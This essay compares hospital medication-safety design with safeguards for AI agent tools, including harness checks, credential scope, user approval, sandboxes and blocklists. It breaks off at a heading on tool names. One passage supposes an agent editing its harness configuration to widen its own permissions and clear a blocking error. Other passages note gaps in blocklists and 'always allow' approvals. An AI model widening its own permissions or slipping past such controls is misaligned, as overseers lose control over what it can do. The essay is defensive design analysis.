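# Forcing functions and error-proofing in medication safety as models for the design of AI agent tools

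## Medication errors, AI agents and the idea of designing mistakes out

A medication error is a failure at any point between a clinician's decision to prescribe a drug and the moment the patient receives it. Hospitals try to reduce these errors by asking staff to take more care, through training, reminders and discipline, and by changing equipment so that a wrong action fails even if the person attempting it doesn't notice the mistake. Engineers call the second approach error-proofing, or *poka-yoke*. It means designing a task so that people cannot make a given mistake, or so that something catches the mistake before it does harm. The strictest form is the forcing function, which stops anyone from completing an action until a stated condition is met. For example, some cars will not start until they are out of gear.

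People who build AI agents face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions for software to execute, such as editing files, sending email or changing a database. An agent trying to do what its user wants can still delete the wrong file, much as a careful nurse can give the wrong drug. Hospitals have decades of experience with safeguards against that kind of error, and agent tools now have counterparts to most of them. For each safeguard, it matters whether it prevents the harmful action or only discourages it, and what drawbacks prevention has. The comparison covers accidents by well-meaning people and agents, not attackers who set out to defeat a safeguard.

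### From the order to the bedside

Heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is among the riskiest that hospitals use. Too much can cause bleeding and too little can let clots form, so the dose depends on the patient's weight and repeated blood tests. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, describes the steps in getting such a drug to a patient. A doctor orders it, choosing the dose, frequency and duration. If the hospital still uses paper orders, a clerk or pharmacist reads and transcribes the order. A pharmacist checks it against the patient's allergies and other drugs, then dispenses the right quantity in the right form. Someone then prepares the dose, which for an infusion includes calculating the pump rate from the drug's concentration in the bag. Finally, a nurse administers it.

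Pharmacists and nurses often catch a doctor's wrong order, but nobody is left to catch an error made at the bedside. Nursing schools therefore teach the "five rights" of administration: right patient, right drug, right dose, right route (such as into a vein or by mouth) and right time. MacDowell, Cabri and Davis (2021), in *Medication Administration Errors*, caution that the five rights do not ensure safety on their own, and note a proposal to add four more, among them right documentation and right reason. Even a longer list only describes what should be true of a dose and does not stop a nurse from giving one that fails an item on it.

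English hospitals make an estimated 37 million medication administration errors a year, of which 2.8 million are moderate or severe in terms of patient harm. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures from a 2021 economic analysis by Elliott and colleagues.

Medication error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. For *Errors Associated With Medication Administration by a Nurse During Hospitalisation*, observers in four regional hospitals watched 58 nurses carry out 6,356 administrations in the summer of 2021. They recorded 461 major errors, or about 7 per 100 administrations, and 12,045 procedural errors, such as failures in identifying the patient or in hygiene, or nearly two per administration. In 2023, Azar, Raffoul and colleagues pooled 33 studies in *Prevalence of medication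 administration errors in hospitalized adults*. Among studies that scored each dose as simply right or wrong, the error rates fell into two clusters, near 15% and near 26%. The clusters differed in whether researchers had divided by doses given, observations made, or total opportunities for error. Differences in country, ward or route did not explain the spread. An error rate alone is therefore weak evidence for comparing hospitals, though even at the low rates, errors happen on every ward every day.

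### Slips and mistakes

The British psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, in which a person intends the right action but does something else, from mistakes, in which a person does what they intended but the intention was wrong. The Institute of Medicine's report *To Err is Human* (2000) illustrates the difference with a prescription. A physician who chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg has made a slip, while one who chooses the wrong drug because of a wrong diagnosis has made a mistake, and either error can kill the patient.

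The Harvard physician Lucian Leape (1994) introduced this psychology to medical readers in *Error in Medicine*. Drawing on Reason, he explained that most skilled work relies on stored routines that need little conscious thought. People check what they are doing from time to time, and a slip happens when a check is due but their attention is elsewhere. Sometimes a familiar routine replaces a less familiar one that starts the same way, as when someone setting out on a trip drives to the office. Sometimes a person performs the right action on the wrong object, as in Leape's example of pouring cream on a pancake. An interruption can also make someone forget what they meant to do. This last kind of slip is likely for a nurse who has four or five patients, is interrupted by colleagues all day and must remember when each dose is due.

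Training does little to prevent slips because the person who slips already knows what to do. The physician who wrote 10 mg knew that the dose was 1 mg. Experience may even make slips a larger share of errors, since experts, as Leape describes them, do much of their work automatically. PSNet's *Systems Approach* (2019) reports that slips far outnumber mistakes, yet hospitals have typically treated every error as a mistake and responded with remedial education or closer supervision. This may change the behaviour of the person who erred, but everyone else on the ward remains as likely as before to make the same error.

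Training is still useful. Slips are the most common errors because so much of what people do is automatic, but according to Leape, people err at a higher rate when they have to reason through an unfamiliar problem, and knowledge helps them do that. In the observational study of four regional hospitals, having less than two years in practice was one of the predictors of nurses' more serious errors. Training and experience seem to reduce errors to some level but no further.

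In a case described by the Institute of Medicine, a nurse who had joined the team a few weeks earlier set up three infusion pumps for a heart operation. One was a slightly different model from those she knew. The anesthesiologist, late from another operation, glanced over the set-up and accepted it. During surgery, one pump let its drug run freely into the patient, who received an overdose but recovered. At the review two weeks later, the anesthesiologist blamed how the tubing had been inserted, and the nurse blamed the anesthesiologist for not checking. Neither knew whether a manufacturer could build a pump that made free flow impossible. The usual response, retraining the nurse, would have changed neither the equipment nor the schedule.

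### Where error-proofing came from

Manufacturers had been designing mistakes out for decades. In the early 1960s Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who also worked with Toyota, visited a plant where workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. Telling them to be careful had not helped. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. A spring left in the dish at the end showed that the switch was incomplete. He came to call such devices *poka-yoke*, literally "avoiding mistakes". ProPublica has collected household examples, including a coffee grinder that runs only with its lid closed, so no one can touch the moving blade. Error-proofing covers devices that reveal a mistake after it happens, like the dish, as well as devices that make one impossible, like the grinder.

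Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, applied the idea to everyday objects in *The Design of Everyday Things*, and medicine took the term "forcing function" from Norman. In the Institute of Medicine's summary of this work, a constraint makes the wrong action hard and a forcing function makes it impossible, a difference that matters when ranking safeguards by strength. Norman also advised designers to assume that errors will still happen, and so to make actions easy to reverse and irreversible ones hard to perform.

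In his 1994 article, Leape argued that hospitals should work this way. He wrote that medicine followed a "perfectibility model", in which properly trained and motivated staff would make no errors, and those who did err deserved blame. He thought doctors, nurses and pharmacists were probably already among the most careful professionals in society. In one intensive care unit he cited, staff performed about 178 separate actions per patient per day and got about 1.7 of them wrong, which is 99% accuracy. Urging staff to be more careful can do little to improve on that. Leape suggested that when a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient, bar codes like those at a supermarket checkout would probably do more good than another lecture on double-checking. He also proposed forcing functions in software. For example, a computerized ordering system could refuse to accept an order for a lethal overdose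 or for a drug to which the patient is allergic.

Five years later the Institute of Medicine, then the US government's main advisory body on health, released *To Err is Human* and turned much of this into policy advice. Its recommendation 8.2 calls on health care organizations to "implement proven medication safety practices". The list that follows includes constraints and forcing functions, along with simplification, standardization, checklists, less reliance on memory and vigilance, and telling look-alike and sound-alike products apart. The committee did not rank these, although a checklist and a forcing function work very differently when a tired person is about to make an error.

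### What an AI agent does, and where a check could sit

An AI agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model cannot access a file or a database directly, so it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness then executes the call, changes it or refuses it. *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a simple agent as a loop that alternates between calls to the model and calls to tools.

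Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old draft of the March report. The folder holds two files, `march_draft.docx` and `march_final.docx`. The harness sends the model the request, along with its standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "arguments": { "path": "/reports/march_final.docx" }
}
```

The harness finds the function with that name, runs it on that path and adds the result ("file deleted") to the model's next input. The model then chooses another action or tells the user that the job is done. The call was well formed and the harness ran it correctly, but the finished report is gone.

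The agent errors Anthropic lists include calling the right tool with the wrong parameters, calling the wrong tool, calling too few tools, and misreading what a tool returns. In Reason's terms, the call above resembles a slip, like 10 mg instead of 1 mg. The same call would have been a mistake if the model had concluded that nobody needed the final report any more. These terms describe how an act relates to its aim and do not imply that a model gets tired or distracted.

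The case against relying on training is somewhat weaker for AI models, because a developer who improves a model improves every copy of it, whereas a hospital that retrains one nurse leaves the others as they were. But a better model still makes some errors, and agents act often. At the 99% accuracy of Leape's intensive care unit, an agent would complete 178 tool calls without an error about one time in six, assuming that the errors were independent.

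The developer could have tried to prevent this call by adding a line to the model's instructions telling it to delete only drafts and to ask before deleting anything else. Wording does affect behaviour. When Anthropic found that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, it steered Claude away from doing so by improving the tool's description. But an instruction relies on the same model that confused the two file names to apply it correctly. The five rights have a similar weakness, because they rely on the person who might make the error to check for it.

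A check in the harness runs after the model has written the call and before anything happens to the file. A few lines of code could block every call to delete a file whose name does not contain "draft", whether or not the model had noticed a problem. They would not help if the model picked the April draft instead of the March one, because nobody wrote a condition for that. They also would not help if the agent could delete the file through a general tool for running commands.

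The check could also be built into the system that the agent acts on. If the agent's account can read final reports but not delete them, the file system blocks any attempt to delete one, whichever tool the request comes through. It also blocks deletions that the user wants, so someone with wider permissions has to carry those out.

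## What makes a safeguard a forcing function

A safeguard is a forcing function for an action if no person or agent can complete the action unless some condition holds, whatever they intend or believe. A microwave oven, for example, heats only while its door is closed. Opening the door cuts the power, so a cook who has forgotten that the oven is on is as safe as one who has checked.

That guarantee covers only condition C. If C is that the door is closed, someone can still heat a sealed jar until it bursts. The guarantee also covers only the routes to A that pass through the safeguard, and it holds only if something other than the actor's own judgement determines whether C is true. Calling a device a forcing function therefore means little unless one names the action and the condition.

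### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman describes three kinds of forcing function. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. Examples are the microwave door and an automatic gearbox that stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. A lock-in prevents people from ending an operation too soon. For example, a program with unsaved work will not close until the user answers a prompt. A lockout keeps people away from a danger or prevents an event. In public buildings in the United States, a gate on the ground floor keeps people fleeing a fire from continuing downstairs into the basement, where they could be trapped.

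Two of these examples fall short of the strict definition. The program only requires the user to answer before it closes, so a user who clicks "don't save" may still lose work. People can also open the gate. Norman calls it a compromise, with enough resistance to make people notice that they are leaving the ground floor but not enough to make them prop it open on ordinary days.

In 2021, the engineers Wan and Bolton stretched the term further in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, counting warning signs and training as "soft" forcing functions, which the strict definition excludes. Their method for choosing among the hard kinds is more useful. They recommend the least restrictive kind that works, because people often rescue a system by improvising in situations its designers did not foresee. An interlock restricts people most, because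 it dictates the order of their actions. A lock-in permits only the actions that belong to the current task, in any order, and a lockout blocks only the actions that make up the error.

The choice between a lockout and an interlock depends on whether the error includes an action that the correct task does not. If it does, a lockout on that action is enough. If it doesn't, no single action distinguishes the error from the correct task, and only an interlock, which checks the order and context of actions, can stop the error.

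In the earlier example, the agent deleted `march_final.docx` when the user wanted the draft deleted. If "delete a file" counts as one action, the right task and the wrong one consist of the same actions, and a lockout on deletion would block both. A lockout can stop only the wrong deletion if deleting the draft and deleting the final report count as different actions, which puts the second outside N, and if someone has recorded beforehand which files the agent may delete. How finely a tool distinguishes between actions therefore limits which safeguards a designer can build on it.

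### Two hierarchies of safeguards

Medication safety specialists rank forcing functions against other safety measures. One widely used ranking comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organization affiliated with the safety body ECRI. The January 2026 version, in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, has ten tiers at three levels of "leverage". An older ranking comes from the National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals. NCPS sorts actions into stronger, intermediate and weaker by how much they rely on people's memory and vigilance. AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, provides an adapted version for other hospitals in its *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*.

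| ISMP tier | ISMP level | Example from ISMP | Closest entry in the NCPS hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions | High | Syringes for feeding tubes and spinal injections that do not fit intravenous tubing | Stronger (engineering control or interlock) |
| Barriers and fail-safes | High | Locked-lid pockets in a drug cabinet; tubing that stops the flow when it comes out of the pump | No separate entry |
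| Automation and computerization | High | Barcode medication administration | Intermediate (software enhancements) |
| Standardization and protocols | Medium | Patient weights in metric units only | Stronger (standardized equipment or process) |
| Redundancies | Medium | Independent double-check before a high-alert drug | Intermediate (redundancy) or weaker (double checks) |
| Warnings, alerts, reminders, checklists | Medium | Soft-stop warnings on a smart pump | Weaker (warnings) or intermediate (checklists) |
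| Rules and policies | Low | A policy on when staff confirm a patient's identity | Weaker |
| Educational programs | Low | Medication safety orientation for new staff | Weaker |
| Available information | Low | Emergency dosing charts on resuscitation carts | No entry |
| Suggestions to "be more careful" | Low | Reminders not to rush and to read the label | No entry |

The categories differ in what happens when a person makes a mistake. A barrier limits access to something dangerous, but someone with legitimate access can still misuse it. A fail-safe puts the equipment into a safe state after a failure. ISMP's example is tubing that closes itself when someone removes it from the pump, which addresses the free flow that gave the heart patient an overdose in the Institute of Medicine's case. Redundancy adds another chance to catch the error, but that can fail too. A warning informs the person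 but leaves the decision to them, and a rule has no effect on anyone who forgets it.

Whether a safeguard is a forcing function or a barrier can depend on which action it is meant to prevent. Concentrated potassium chloride can kill a patient who receives it undiluted, and many hospitals no longer keep it on wards. A slide from ISMP Canada quotes the Harvard School of Public Health calling its removal one of the best examples of a forcing function. In the 2026 hierarchy, restricting where a hospital stores such drugs is a barrier. Both labels can be right. Removal makes it impossible to inject a vial picked up by mistake from the ward shelf, so it is a forcing function for that action. It is only a barrier to the drug reaching a patient at all, because the pharmacy can still send it up.

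ISMP and NCPS both put forcing functions at the top of their rankings and training and policy at the bottom, but they disagree about much of what lies between. ISMP rates automation above standardization, while NCPS does the reverse. ISMP rates warnings as medium in strength, and NCPS rates them as weak. NCPS also lists visible involvement by hospital leaders among its stronger actions, although such involvement does not make any error impossible.

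A measure's placement also depends on how someone describes it. ISMP's list classes an independent double-check before a high-alert drug as a medium-leverage redundancy. It classes a rule that two pharmacy staff must independently double-check every children's preparation as a low-leverage policy, although a second person checks the drug in both cases. Recording weights only in metric units is standardization, but it is also a forcing function if the software doesn't allow users to enter pounds.

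### Hard cases

Barcode medication administration resembles a forcing function, but nurses can bypass it. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the order. If the nurse can override a mismatch, the system only forces the nurse to get a match or override it, which is much weaker than forcing a match. The nurse can also give the drug without scanning anything, because the scanner doesn't physically control the syringe. This is consistent with ISMP's choice to list barcode scanning under automation rather than forcing functions.

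One of ISMP's examples of a forcing function is a hard stop in an electronic record that keeps clinicians from changing the intravenous route on an order for vincristine, a cancer drug that is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid. The hard stop is a forcing function for electronic orders but not for the injection itself, because a doctor who writes the order on paper during a computer outage never encounters it. A syringe that does not fit the spinal needle acts later in the process, so it covers both electronic and paper orders.

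A smart pump is an infusion pump that checks the programmed dose against stored limits. When a dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can dismiss. The nurse only has to press a button to proceed, and a nurse who is mistaken about the dose will press it in good faith. Before releasing a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, some drug cabinets can require the user to enter whether the patient is on a ventilator. The cabinet cannot ensure that the answer is true, and ISMP classes this safeguard as an alert.

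Agent tools have an even weaker form of the same device. A deletion tool might run only if the call includes the argument `"confirm": true`. The same model chooses the file and fills in this argument, usually in the same call, so the argument adds no independent check on the choice. It may sometimes lead the model to choose better, as a well-placed label may help a nurse, but it does not block a mistaken deletion.

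If the harness instead asks the user and waits for a reply, the model cannot supply the answer, so the approval step is a forcing function for the agent. It is a soft limit for the user, who can dismiss it with one click. Whether a limit is hard or soft therefore depends on whose error it is meant to stop.

### The argument for the ranking

Advocates of constraints usually argue that they prevent more harm than safeguards that rely on attention, for two reasons. The first is that people who rely on attention will sometimes fail however careful they are, as the staff in Leape's intensive care unit did. Donald Berwick of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, quoted in AHRQ's *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, says that being careful helps but "brings us nowhere near perfection". The second is that a constraint works the same way whether or not the person is paying attention.

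The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true only at the moment of action. Choosing the right condition, building the check and keeping it current all take vigilance, though from fewer people and usually under less pressure. This is often a good trade, but one mistake can then affect more patients. If a pharmacist enters a wrong limit in a pump's drug library, every patient on that drug has the wrong protection, whereas a nurse who misreads a dose endangers one patient.

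Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless we also know how many errors each measure covers. Suppose that staff make 100 errors of a certain kind each year. A new connector makes 20 of them impossible, while a double check catches half of all 100. The double check prevents 30 more errors than the connector, even though the connector never fails on the errors it covers. The hierarchies rank measures by how reliably they work on the errors they cover, and do not account for how many errors that is or how often staff find another way to do the task. ISMP recommends combining measures from several levels, since a single one is rarely enough.

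### Objections from healthcare

Little direct evidence shows that measures near the top of a hierarchy prevent more harm in hospitals. ISMP says the order of its hierarchy rests on human factors engineering, the study of how people interact with equipment and surroundings. The ECRI article lists one reference, *To Err is Human*, which contains no such ranking. The engineering case is plausible, and nobody needs a trial to show that a syringe that does not fit cannot deliver a drug. But evidence about one device and one action does not establish that every "high-leverage" measure works better than every "medium" one.

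Research on hospital investigations has not filled the gap. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of what hospitals recommended after investigating their own incidents. Of 4,579 recommendations, 223 were strong by the Veterans Affairs criteria and only 16 were forcing functions. The studies judged effectiveness either by a recommendation's place in a hierarchy, which cannot test whether the hierarchy is right, or by whether incidents recurred, which they reported patchily.

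*Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at a Toronto hospital network. Staff set aside more time for recommendations during incident reviews and classified each one by its level in the hierarchy. The share of recommendations aimed at systems instead of individuals rose from 16% to 30%, but the project team's statistical chart did not show a sustained shift attributable to the project. Preventable harm across the network also fell, but the team could not attribute this to the hierarchy because the hospitals were running several other safety projects at once. The team also acknowledged that staff had probably classified some recommendations wrongly.

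The most direct criticism comes from Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*. They rated 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams at four British hospitals, using a hierarchy from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which places replacing a hazard above engineering controls and puts training and procedures near the bottom. Of the 42 measures, 35 were weak. One forcing function, prescribing software that required a pharmacist's check before releasing a prescription, ranked only as intermediate. The only strong measure was a switch to one standard type of pump for preventing blood clots.

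One reading is that the teams were poor at designing safeguards. Liberati and colleagues instead question the hierarchy, on three grounds:

- A label such as "training" covers everything from a lecture to a team simulation, and these differ greatly in quality and effect.
- A ranking made in advance ignores whether the measure fits the hazard. If clinicians lack the knowledge to carry out a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment.
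- The hierarchy leaves out what makes a measure last in a real hospital, such as support from managers and respected clinicians.

They prefer a scheme by Charles Vincent and René Amalberti that sorts measures into five strategies without ranking them, so the choice depends on the setting. Strict controls suit work that people can specify precisely, while monitoring and adaptation suit work that keeps changing.

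The study did not measure whether any of the 42 measures reduced harm, so it cannot show that the "weak" ones worked. Its point about fit is still strong and agrees with the distinction between slips and mistakes. A forcing function suits a slip, where the correct action is known and a machine can check for it. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, and there may be no condition a machine could test. The study's point about quality also applies to forcing functions. A check that lets an agent delete any file with "draft" in its name would let it delete `draft_policy_signed_final.docx`, even though a hierarchy would place this check in the top tier.

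Others have revised the hierarchy or continued to use it. Wood and Wiegmann (2020), in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, kept a ranking but based it on how far a measure changes the system, using a multi-part definition of "systems change". In England, trainers have encouraged the health service's patient safety specialists to use a hierarchy of controls when choosing between actions. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026) reports that 483 specialists completed the course. A hierarchy still helps prompt people to look for a constraint before settling for a reminder, but it is less useful for predicting how much harm a particular measure will prevent.

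### What replaces physical shape in software

A feeding syringe's shape keeps it from connecting to an intravenous line. A tool call is text, so designers of agent tools need a substitute for this physical barrier.

The simplest forcing function is to leave a tool out of the harness. If the harness has no `delete_file` function, a call to it returns an error and the file remains. This is a lockout, and it works as long as no other tool can delete the file.

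Another way to block an action is to give the agent a credential that doesn't permit it, as with the account that could read final reports but not delete them. A credential is a secret, such as an API token, that proves to a system that the caller may act. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits.

A check in the harness can do more because it can take circumstances into account. The harness might refuse to delete a file until a backup exists, which is an interlock, or refuse to end the task while a database change is half finished, which is a lock-in. Such a check is a forcing function only if it verifies the condition itself, for example by looking for the backup in storage. A check that accepts the model's statement that it has made a backup is just another version of `"confirm": true`.

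None of these substitutes works if the agent can change it. An agent that can edit the harness's configuration might widen its own permissions just to clear an error that is blocking its task.

### Which agent controls code enforces

Wang, Li and Tian's April 2026 survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, shows how products on the market divide between these methods and simply trusting the model. It covers 21 production agent systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed internal safeguards. It is mainly about attacks, but what enforces a rule matters just as much for accidents.

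They found written policies in 14 of the 21 systems, approval by the user during a task in 15, and limits on which tools, files or networks the agent can reach in 16. The policies vary most in how the system enforces them:

| What applies the policy | Examples | What an error by the agent's model can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | `CLAUDE.md` files in Claude Code, rules files in Cursor, planning instructions in Devin | Break the policy |
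| A second model | Guardrails in CrewAI | Break the policy if the second model misses the error |
| Developer's code that runs at set points | Hooks in Claude Code, middleware in LangChain | Nothing that the code checks for correctly |
| A separate rule engine | Claude Code's blocklist, rules in Codex and Gemini CLI | Only what the rules do not cover |
| The operating system or cloud platform | Claude Code's sandbox, access controls in Amazon Bedrock | Only what the boundary permits |

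Wang and colleagues count 14 production policy layers, five of which rely on the model's own compliance. A `CLAUDE.md` file, for example, contains written instructions that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code adds to what the model reads. Wang and colleagues call this approach "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That is fair when an attacker can insert contrary instructions, but too harsh for accidents. Written instructions do change what models do, as Anthropic's fix to Claude's web searches showed. They make an error less frequent without ruling it out, so they belong with rules and training in the medical hierarchies.

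The same product often appears in several rows. A developer can write "never delete final reports" in `CLAUDE.md` and rely on the model to follow it, or write a hook that checks each deletion and blocks those of final reports. Only the hook is a forcing function, even if the rule is worded identically. The rows that involve code also differ in coverage. Claude Code's blocklist matches particular commands, such as `curl`, which downloads data from the internet, so it would miss a script that downloads the same data another way. A sandbox restricts what the agent's programs can reach, so it can block the connection whatever command opens it.

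User approval is partly a forcing function. In most of these products, code enforces the pause, so the model cannot skip it, but the outcome then depends on the user's attention. Limits on scope are closer to real lockouts when software applies them. However, some users write those limits in plain language in a rules file, where they work only if the model follows them.

The strongest controls are the hardest to set up. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary users mostly write policies in plain language, which rely on the model to follow them, while rule engines and access controls require a developer or administrator. Defaults matter for the same reason. OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox with network access off, which protects even a user who never opens the settings, whereas the coding tool Aider has no sandbox.

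Even limits that code enforces can loosen during use. In most of the surveyed systems, users can widen an agent's permissions mid-task, often by clicking "always allow", more easily than they can narrow them. After that click, the harness still checks each later call of that kind, but the check always passes.

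## Tall-man lettering, and the names, labels and instructions given to agents

Dopamine and dobutamine both support a failing circulation, and their names differ by only a few letters. To help staff tell them apart, many hospitals and manufacturers print the names as DOPamine and DOBUTamine, a style called tall-man lettering. The wrong vial is still as easy to pick up and inject, so the lettering can help only if it makes someone notice the difference in time.

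In theory, tall-man lettering prevents some mix-ups by making similar drug names look less alike, so that people misread them less often. Even if this works, the capitals cannot help a doctor who remembers the wrong name or a nurse who mishears one over the telephone.

ISMP (2023) publishes a list of recommended spellings alongside a shorter one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started in 2001. ISMP capitalizes each pair of names from the first letter where they differ, then returns their shared ending to lower case, so the antidepressants duloxetine and fluoxetine become DULoxetine and FLUoxetine. If the result is hard to read, ISMP looks for another spelling. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended tall-man lettering in 2007 but does not require it. The World Health Organization also endorses it.

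### Evidence from laboratories

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read or searched for drug names. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) covered 16 studies, of which 13 took place in laboratories and 11 tested tall-man lettering. Of the seven experiments that compared error rates, six found significantly fewer errors with tall-man letters and one found more, possibly because its participants made few errors in any condition. In a British experiment by Filik and colleagues, 20 people without medical training looked for drugs among mock packs. They made errors 7.8% of the time with lowercase names and 3% with tall-man lettering.

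These experiments support the use of capitals better than they support the theory that capitals help by marking where two names differ. In Darker, Gerrett and colleagues' *The influence of 'Tall Man' lettering on errors of visual perception* (2011), 144 health professionals made errors on 22% of lowercase names, 16% of tall-man names and 16% of names printed entirely in capitals. Since full capitals don't mark where names differ, the benefit may come mostly from larger letters. Other kinds of emphasis work too. In a Chinese experiment, engineering students' error rate was 24.2% with plain lower case, 8.0% with tall-man letters and 5.1% with boldface.

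In a later experiment, Filik and colleagues showed 56 people pairs of names, some identical and some similar. Tall-man letters cut errors on the similar pairs from 17.2% to 11.1%, but errors on the identical pairs rose from 19.6% to 22.3%. The capitals may have made people more likely to judge any two names different, as well as better at telling similar names apart.

Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter are more skeptical of this research in their *BMJ Quality & Safety* editorial, *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* They found that only eight of 13 experiments showed lower error rates, and they suspect that some participants tried to produce the result the experimenters wanted. In one study, the lettering helped only after the experimenters had explained its purpose. Most hospital staff presumably know the purpose too, but a nurse near the end of a long shift is unlikely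 to be thinking about it.

Newer experiments are more realistic but still small. In 2023, Lohmeyer and colleagues asked 30 critical care nurses to pick a syringe from a set with similar labels, and tall-man lettering reduced wrong choices from 5.3% to 0.7%. But the nurses made only nine errors in the whole experiment, and 22 of the 30 made none.

### The study of 42 hospitals

Larmené-Beld and colleagues found only one study of tall-man lettering in working hospitals. That study, by Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), used pharmacy records from 42 American children's hospitals, covering more than 1.6 million stays between 2004 and 2012. As Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy* explains, they looked for patients whose order for one drug was soon replaced by an order for a drug with a similar name, which might mean that someone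 had caught a mix-up. They found about 0.9 such switches per 1,000 stays, or roughly four per hospital per year. The rate did not fall after the Joint Commission recommended tall-man lettering in 2007, nor did it change abruptly around that date.

The accompanying editorial raised several objections to this study. The most serious is that Zhong and colleagues did not know which hospitals had adopted the lettering, when, or for which drugs. A 2016 ISMP survey, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, found that some hospitals had trouble fitting mixed-case names into their electronic records.

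The choice of drugs may also have hidden an effect. Some pairs on ISMP's list are easily confused brand names, such as Prozac and Prograf, but the hospital data contained only generic names, which for these two drugs are fluoxetine and tacrolimus and are not easy to confuse. The method counted only switches within four days, so it missed every error that nobody caught. It could also count a legitimate change of treatment as an error, because nobody checked the patients' charts.

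These objections explain how Zhong and colleagues could have missed a real benefit, but they are not evidence of one. The study is best read as a test of advising American hospitals to use tall-man lettering. That advice produced no visible drop in corrected mix-ups, either because the lettering does little or because too few hospitals used it. To distinguish between these explanations, the editorial proposes a trial that would randomly assign hospitals to use the lettering or not and then check charts for errors.

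### Remembered saves

ISMP thinks hospitals should not wait for such a trial. It argues that demanding irrefutable proof undervalues the existing experiments and anecdotes. In ECRI's *ISMP Adds Seven Name Pairs*, ISMP's president, Rita Jew, calls tall-man lettering clearly effective and says it costs little or nothing.

ISMP also cites a survey of practitioners from late 2022. According to the trade publication Healthcare Packaging, the survey had 298 respondents, including pharmacists, nurses and pharmacy technicians. Of the respondents, 95% thought that tall-man letters help prevent errors, and 87% remembered at least one occasion when the letters had stopped them from prescribing, transcribing, dispensing or giving the wrong drug.

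The survey shows that staff notice the capitals and that most respondents want to keep them. It also makes it hard to believe that the capitals never help, but it cannot show how often they do. At the editorial's rate of about one wrong-drug error per 1,000 dispensed prescriptions, a pharmacist who dispenses 10,000 prescriptions a year for ten years would make about 100 such errors. If that pharmacist remembers one error that the capitals prevented, the capitals could be preventing 1% of errors or most of them.

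People are also more likely to remember the times tall-man lettering worked, because someone who reads past the capitals and gives the wrong drug may never find out. Those who remember the capitals stopping an error cannot know whether they would have caught it anyway. ISMP recruited respondents through an open call, which AHRQ PSNet (2022) carried, so people who already cared about tall-man lettering were probably more likely to answer.

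The claim about cost is stronger, though the editorial disputes it as well. Hospital software staff have limited time, and changing how drug names appear takes hours they could spend on measures with better evidence. Still, the change is cheap by the standards of hospital equipment, and it doesn't block anyone's legitimate work. ISMP is now taking part in a four-year, FDA-funded comparison of text enhancements, run by the editorial's lead author, Bruce Lambert.

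### Similar names and long menus

Regulators could refuse to approve a new drug name that is too similar to an existing one, instead of relying on tall-man lettering to distinguish them, but they would need to know which names people will confuse. Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, showed or played 77 drug names to 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians under conditions that made the names hard to see, hear or remember. Names with more errors in these tests also tended to have more errors in a national pharmacy chain, with a correlation of 0.50, so the tests account for about a quarter of the variation in the chain's error rates between names. This makes the tests useful for screening new names, but the result does not show that tall-man lettering reduces confusion between similar ones.

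Similar spelling does not explain every mix-up, either. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, scored 95 pairs from the FDA and ISMP lists with the FDA's software, which rates similarity from 0 to 100. Just under half scored 70 or more, the threshold for high similarity. Morphine and hydromorphone scored only 56, yet staff continue to confuse them, sometimes fatally, despite efforts to distinguish the names. For 72% of the names, some other drug on the market scored as more similar than the listed partner, so capitals that distinguish a name from its listed partner may not distinguish it from other similar names.

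Electronic prescribing has moved many of these errors from handwriting to menus. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* describes a British safety alert from November 2025 about staff who recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, which is not an antibiotic. On some allergy screens, typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. Tall-man lettering does not help there, because the correct entry is not on the screen for comparison.

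Julia Scott, a hospital pharmacist whom the journal interviewed, suggests making prescribers type more letters before a menu appears. A search for "gaba" can offer both gabapentin and pregabalin, while "gabap" leaves only gabapentin. This removes the wrong drug from the menu instead of marking it, but typing takes longer.

### Tool names and descriptions

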